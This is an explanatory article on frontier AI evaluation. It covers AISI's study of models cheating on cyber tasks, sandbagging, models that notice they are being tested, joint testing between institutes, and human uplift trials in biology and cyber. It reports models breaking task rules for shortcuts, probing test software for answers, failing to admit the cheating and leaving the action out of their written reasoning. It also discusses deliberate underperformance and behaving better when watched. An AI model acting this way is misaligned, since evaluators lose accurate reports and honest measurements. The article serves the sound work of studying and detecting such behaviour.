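In July 2026 AISI published a study of how often models cheat in cyber tasks. It defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI doesn't assume that they meant to deceive anyone. All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, in The Decoder, gives the rates.

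| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives an interval of about 11% to 17%. If the other models had a similar number of runs, adjacent models in the table are too close to rank, though the top and bottom models probably differ.

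The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not targets, and probed the testing software for the answer. AISI found no link between a model's capability and how often it cheated. AISI thinks training methods matter a great deal. The two Anthropic models cheated less often, which fits this view, but five models from two companies are not enough to show it.

#### How AISI counted the cases

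A language model read each transcript and labelled the attempts. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used cases people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The rates are lower bounds because the monitor can miss cheating. For instance, if it missed a fifth of the runs with cheating, GPT-5.4's true rate would be nearly 18%.

An attempt to cheat does not always produce a false success. Cheating could have raised GPT-5.4's score by at most 14 points, if every attempt had succeeded on a task the model would otherwise have failed. AISI reads the transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result. It says that, to its knowledge, cheating has not inflated those results, though it can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed. Cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

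Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable check. They did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, because it chooses when to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether a step was against the rules and then took it anyway.

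That leaves the record of actions, which takes a long time to read. Reading 475 transcripts for a single model at 20 minutes each would take one person about 158 hours, or four working weeks. AISI has released Inspect Scout, which analyses transcripts in bulk, and Transect, which helps an evaluator follow an agent's work, choose what to read closely and check an interpretation against the record. AISI expects these checks to become less effective as models improve, and warns that pressure to work quickly may leave too little time for them.

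### Models that hold back or notice the test

A model could also lower its score on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer might have trained it to fail certain tests, or the model might have inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions. In 2024, the AI Security Institute was concerned that someone might manipulate future systems to fail particular tasks.

The cheating study suggests the opposite, since its models broke the rules to score higher. But its tasks had an obvious goal, finding the hidden flag, so it provides little evidence about a model that has a reason to look weak.

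Crude sandbagging is easy to detect. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, random guessing gives about 25 correct answers, and it gives 10 or fewer less than one time in a thousand. A model that scores 10 can almost certainly identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. If the model instead imitated a weaker one, with a believable score and mistakes, its score alone would not reveal the sandbagging.

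In 2025 AISI evaluated ten detection methods in an auditing game, an exercise in which investigators try to identify models that are hiding an ability. One approach is to give the model a little extra training. If a few correct examples raise its score from 30% to 70%, the ability was probably there already. The evaluator doesn't have to prove that the model was holding back, because the 70% score is the one that matters for misuse. The developer has to allow the training, and the approach works less well on long agent tasks, for which correct examples are scarce.

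A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would elsewhere. AISI's experiment with OpenClaw showed that an agent can identify the organisation testing it. Test awareness can bias results in the other direction too. In Anthropic's simulations, recognising the test made newer models less careful, and they misbehaved only after stating that the environment was simulated.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of the runs in which it writes that it is being tested, and in 10% of the others. If it writes this in 80% of runs, the evaluator will measure a rate of 3.6%, although the rate in real use could be close to 10%. Reporting the two groups separately would help, but only if the model writes down its suspicions. The cheating study suggests that evaluators can't rely on models to do so.

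Evaluators may learn more by changing the environment and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. They could run the same task in an obvious test and in a close copy of a real workplace. A large difference in behaviour would show that the setting matters, but a small one would be harder to interpret because the model may have recognised both as tests. In April 2026, AISI described its work on how features of the environment affect whether models act against users' intentions.

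### Shared checks

An institute can't easily see the faults in its own methods, so governments have begun to test models together. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. According to AISI, a wider international exercise in July 2025 tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks.

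Much of this work is done through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that Britain would publish best practice for evaluating models at the institutes' July meeting. The Network met in Seoul in July to continue outlining that best practice. AISI's accounts of the February and July discussions both have "open questions" in their titles, which suggests the institutes are still far from a settled standard.

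Britain also has agreements with individual countries. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 deal to share findings, develop good practice and make staff exchanges possible. The exchanges may be the most useful part, because testers make many choices, such as when to give up on a prompt, that are never recorded in the written method.

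In the United States, NIST has drafted guidance on automated benchmarks. Such benchmarks are the easiest part of a suite to standardise because two institutes can run the same questions with the same software and settings, whereas expert red teaming depends much more on who does it.

On 12 October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes it as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. AISI presents it as a view of which practices developers need most urgently, with a plan to develop those practices with industry and others. It is therefore closer to a list of priorities than to a standard an auditor could apply.

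### Why institutes get different results

Raconteur reports that institutes around the world use different assessments, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences between the British and American methods. These differences are a practical problem for developers, who may have to respond to two sets of findings about one model.

Institutes rarely publish results on the same model, so it is hard to say how often they disagree. Both the American centre and AISI have estimated how far GLM-5.2 lags behind closed models. The American estimate, based on overall capability, falls between AISI's two estimates, one from separate cyber tasks and the other from a cyber range. The choice of test therefore mattered more here than the choice of institute.

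Two institutes can get different results from the same tasks. One may allow ten times as many tokens or use a better scaffold. They may also treat cheating differently. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks properly and finds the answers to another 8 online, an institute that counts every correct answer reports 58%, while one that reads the transcripts and excludes those 8 reports 50%.

When two institutes get different scores for the same version of a model, they can look for the cause by exchanging one part of the test at a time. Suppose the first gets 60% and the second 45%, and the second then reruns its own tasks with the first's scaffold and gets 58%. The scaffold accounts for 13 of the 15 points, which leaves 2 for the tasks, graders and any other differences. This takes a few days of computing, but each institute has to let the other see software or tasks that it would normally keep secret.

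## Whether scores predict real-world harm

Two institutes can agree on a model's score and still not know whether the model makes an attack more likely. A high score is a reason to expect harm only if four premises hold:

1. The model can really do the test tasks, and didn't get its score from a generous grader or a leaked answer.
2. The tasks capture a barrier that stops attackers today.
3. People can use the model's help to get past that barrier.
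4. No other barrier stops them.

Evaluators test the first premise by checking tasks, graders and statistics. They test the second by comparing scores with results in the real setting or a close substitute, as AISI did when a laboratory carried out some of the protocols written by models. Testing the third requires a human uplift trial. The fourth is the hardest to test because nobody can stage a whole attack to see where it fails, so governments have to rely on intelligence about real groups, the history of past attempts and expert judgement.

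The conclusion is less certain than any of the premises. Suppose an official gives the four premises probabilities of 95%, 70%, 50% and 30%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is about 10%, which may be enough to act on if the harm is grave. Perfect automated testing would raise the first probability to 100% but add only half a percentage point to the overall chance. A trial that raised the third probability from 50% to 80% would bring the overall chance to 16%.

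Until recently, developers often needed to examine only the first premise. According to METR (2026), they could use biology tests to help rule out risks because models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, so the argument depends on the other three premises.

### How an uplift trial works

The laboratory trial that AISI ordered from Imperial College Projects in 2024 tests the third premise with web-search, AI and human-expert groups. The DSIT notice describes it only briefly, but a later American trial shows how such a study runs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight weeks of laboratory work by 153 novices at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts.

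Researchers first choose a stand-in task that needs the same skills as the harmful work but has a harmless result. Hong and colleagues set five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence. For each task, participants got a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them useless, but no instructions on how to do the work.

Next, the researchers publicly register the main outcome, which in this trial was completing all three core tasks. The team made the success criterion for one task easier after the trial ended, which would normally be a bad sign, but it did so before the analysts knew who had used AI.

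Participants are then randomly assigned different kinds of help. An independent statistician assigned 76 people to web search alone and 77 to web search plus AI, using a public source of random numbers that nobody could manipulate. Because the AI group kept its web search, the comparison measures what AI adds to existing tools. DSIT's notice does not specify whether its AI group could also search the web.

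Active Site had to keep the groups apart during the trial, so it blocked AI tools on the search group's devices and network, and barred everyone from messaging people who might help. Both groups had taken a four-hour lesson in using language models before the assignment. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

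The people who score the work must not know who did it. Two couriers collected samples marked with random codes and mixed the groups' samples together before scoring. The participants knew which group they were in, so disappointment or enthusiasm could have affected how hard they worked. The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures in the main analysis, so a group couldn't look better by losing its weakest members.

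DSIT's design includes a group that the American trial lacked, in which novices get help from a human expert. If 10% of novices succeeded with web search, 25% with AI and 60% with an expert, the AI would add 15 points, or 30% of the expert's 50-point gain. If only 12% succeeded with the expert, the task would be too hard for any adviser to make much difference in the time allowed, and a poor result for AI would be weak evidence that its advice was bad. Because Hong and colleagues had no such group, we can't tell from their main result whether the advice was bad or the participants lacked the manual skill to follow it.

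### What the trials found

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the search group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the true ratio of the AI group's success rate to the search group's could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The other outcomes mostly favoured AI. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the search group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend.

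After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. (The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence.) An analysis chosen at that stage is weaker evidence than a preregistered one, but this one makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely.

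Studies of written work found much larger effects. In the AI Security Institute's protocol study, non-experts' odds of success were 4.7 times as high with a model. Their probability of success rose by a smaller factor, which can't be calculated because the institute does not give the underlying rates. If half the search group had succeeded, for example, 82% would have succeeded with AI, or 1.6 times as many.

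*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that accuracy rose only from 5% to 17%, so even the assisted novices failed most of the time. This is a fair warning against relying on the multiple alone, but 12 more successes per hundred attempts could matter a great deal if many people try.

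AISI also commissioned a cyber trial from RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people of varying skill to complete three simulated attacks.

| What participants did | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% without AI |
| Wrote laboratory protocols | Odds of a feasible protocol 4.7 times as high |
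| Answered biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Carried out simulated cyber-attacks | Mostly no significant gain in completed attacks |

AI seems to help most with producing text and least with carrying out a long sequence of steps. The same pattern appeared within the cyber trial, where novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Aguirre and colleagues call the early gain "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to continue.

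The AI Security Institute's internal studies seem to be an exception to the pattern. They found that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But the institute has not published the number of participants, the success rates or a comparison with web search. More than half of Active Site's search group succeeded at one core task without AI, so success with a model is not by itself evidence of uplift. Heavier use may not explain the success either, since determined people may both ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues looked for a link between use and success on their easiest core task and didn't find one.

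### Why the results differ

The laboratory and written studies measured different outcomes, which probably explains most of the gap between their results. Someone asked to write a protocol can hand in roughly what the model wrote, so the study comes close to testing the model itself. In the laboratory, the same person has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model and act on the reply. Even in tasks done on a computer, people didn't get everything the models could offer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them.

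The age of the models explains less, because the two bodies of evidence are probably only months apart. Active Site's participants began with models from the first half of 2025 and got GPT-5 partway through, and AISI's Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025.

Training could matter more. Active Site's AI group received one four-hour lesson, and 40% of the group never sent a model a photograph, although a picture may be the quickest way for a novice to explain a problem. The group became less confident that AI was helping between the second and the eighth week, while the search group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

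The trials also differed in their safeguards. In the cyber trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to try three or more follow-ups. The cyber result is therefore closer to what a public user would get, while Active Site's is closer to what the model can do without safeguards.

The laboratory trial's main weakness was its low statistical power, the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size. The team planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which about 75 people in each group would be enough, but the tasks were far harder than expected. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. It would have needed roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial was still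 far larger than earlier public laboratory trials, which had ten participants or fewer.

No public randomised trial has yet tested novices using 2026 models in a laboratory. Anthropic has tested how much its Claude Mythos Preview helps trained biologists, but the biologists wrote plans and did no laboratory work. The best evidence on how newer models would change the 2025 trial's result comes from a re-examination of that trial.

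### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Many critics of biology benchmarks think the benchmarks overstate the danger because the real barrier is tacit skill. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and includes a muscle memory that nobody can get from reading. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests people needed to see the work done. Trained scientists seem to have a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

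The same critics can point out that the participants had an easier task than an attacker would. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Hong and colleagues accept that success would not have shown that a novice could set up a laboratory or finish such a project alone. Materials may be becoming less of an obstacle, since Hindustan Times reports that some basic toolkits cost a few hundred dollars online. But a working laboratory requires more than a toolkit, and neither the benchmarks nor the trial tested whether a novice could get one.

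*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) challenges the idea that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, read participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one of the core tasks. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to make a plan, which required only a computer. The original analysis recorded 60 people in the AI group as reaching the planning step and 56 as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) then succeeded, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

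But many of the 56 had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41%, twice the rate implied by the original figures. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan may also have been better at the rest of the task. Still, of the 48 who reached this step and failed, 31 were using a plan that could not have worked.

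The models often caused these mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues write that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial could find more uplift. SecureBio wins government contracts to test for this kind of risk, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the trial.

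Defenders of the tacit-skill argument can still reasonably point out that 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, even though they were given a laboratory with everything they needed. A better model could have corrected the other 31 plans without improving anyone's hands-on skill.

However, 55% of the search group completed the easiest core task, which experts had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit skill. People had apparently learned some of that skill from videos. Revill and Jefferson had already argued that information technology was partly eroding the barrier of tacit knowledge. The participants also had only 156 hours, in 39 four-hour sessions, while a determined group could practise for years.

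Neither side can treat tacit skill as a single barrier, either high or low. In the task that Rodriguez and colleagues examined, bad advice seems to have mattered at least as much as poor technique, and advice is the part that has been improving. The trial provides much less evidence about the whole path to a weapon, which also involves materials, equipment and secrecy.

METR's post, by one of the trial's senior authors, adds two reasons why such trials may understate the risk. People may take months to learn to use a new model well, and other companies may take as long to build helpful tools on top of it. The trial also covered only novices. A team of experts might gain more from the same model, but a trial with expert teams would be harder to recruit for and score, especially if the work was new. The author still thinks the 2025 result shows a lower risk than most experts had inferred from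 benchmarks alone. That seems right for novices using the models available that summer.

### From uplift to harm

Even a large effect in a trial would not establish the fourth premise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to estimate how trial results bear on real danger: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

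Before the results were known, the median forecast was that 12% of the search group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. With so few people in each group, this ranking could be partly luck, but it is a reason not to rely on specialists alone to judge how hard a barrier is to overcome.

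The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned the trial's result. In the follow-up survey, they imagined a new trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded while the search group's success rate stayed at 5%. Their median estimate then rose to 0.7%.

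A fivefold increase in novices' success roughly doubled the forecasters' estimated risk. They evidently believed that other barriers would stop most of the people who gained the ability, or that few of those people would want to cause harm. These figures are opinions that nobody can check against a count of outbreaks, but they give officials a way to discuss how much uplift should worry them, which a benchmark score alone does not.

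### Setting an alarm on a cheaper test

Nobody can run an eight-week trial on every new model, so the AI Security Institute wants to use human studies to identify what level of capability is worrying, and automated tests to check whether models reach it.

Suppose a trial gives three models to separate groups of novices. The models score 30%, 45% and 60% on a question set, and they raise the novices' success rates in the laboratory by 1, 4 and 12 percentage points. If officials have decided that an increase of 10 points calls for stronger safeguards, a straight line between the last two results gives a matching score of about 56%. An evaluator might flag any model that scores 50% or more, because a false alarm leads only to a closer look. The question set can then screen each new model in days.

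The weak part of this method is the trial data. With 75 people in each group and success rates near 20%, each uplift figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points, more than the whole range in the example. Reducing the margin to 4 percentage points would take nearly 800 people per group. Participants in Active Site's trial moved freely between models, so the trial measured one effect for a mixture of models and can't supply even three rough data points.

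Even a sound link between test scores and how much a model helps people can break later. A new model may score 75%, higher than any model in the trial, and the relationship may not hold at that level. Its developer may have trained it on similar questions, which raises the score without making the model more helpful. Users may also get better at using the same model. If novices can reproduce half of what a model knows, a model that scores 60% brings them to 30%. If practice raises that share to 80%, the same model brings them to 48%, but its automated test score is still 60%.

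The reasoning from scores to harm is weakest when a model does the work itself instead of advising someone. Participants in RAND's cyber trial, which ended in January 2026, used models from 2025. By April, Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step attack on AISI's undefended range without human help. A threshold based on how well novices follow advice would be little use for such a model, because the third premise hardly matters when no novice is involved. Biology is different as long as somebody has to do the laboratory work, though Hong and colleagues expect that tools for automating that work could change the result there too.

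Better automated tests might keep scores predictive of real-world harm for longer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a set of 100 routine tasks built on raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in many existing tests may leave out the ambiguity of real work. This makes it easier to believe that scores predict real-world results, but someone would still have to compare the scores with what people achieve in a laboratory.

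METR's post proposes new trials about every six months, with automated tests in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark cost and more than another did, and most of that was the fixed cost of setup. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. The schedule also depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release, which isn't possible with an open-weight model.

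Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so a developer that waits for a result before it starts building safeguards will finish them too late. The post therefore distinguishes the point at which a developer should start work on safeguards from the later point at which they must be reliable. In the example above, work might start at a score of 40%, early enough to build and test the filters before any model reaches 56%.
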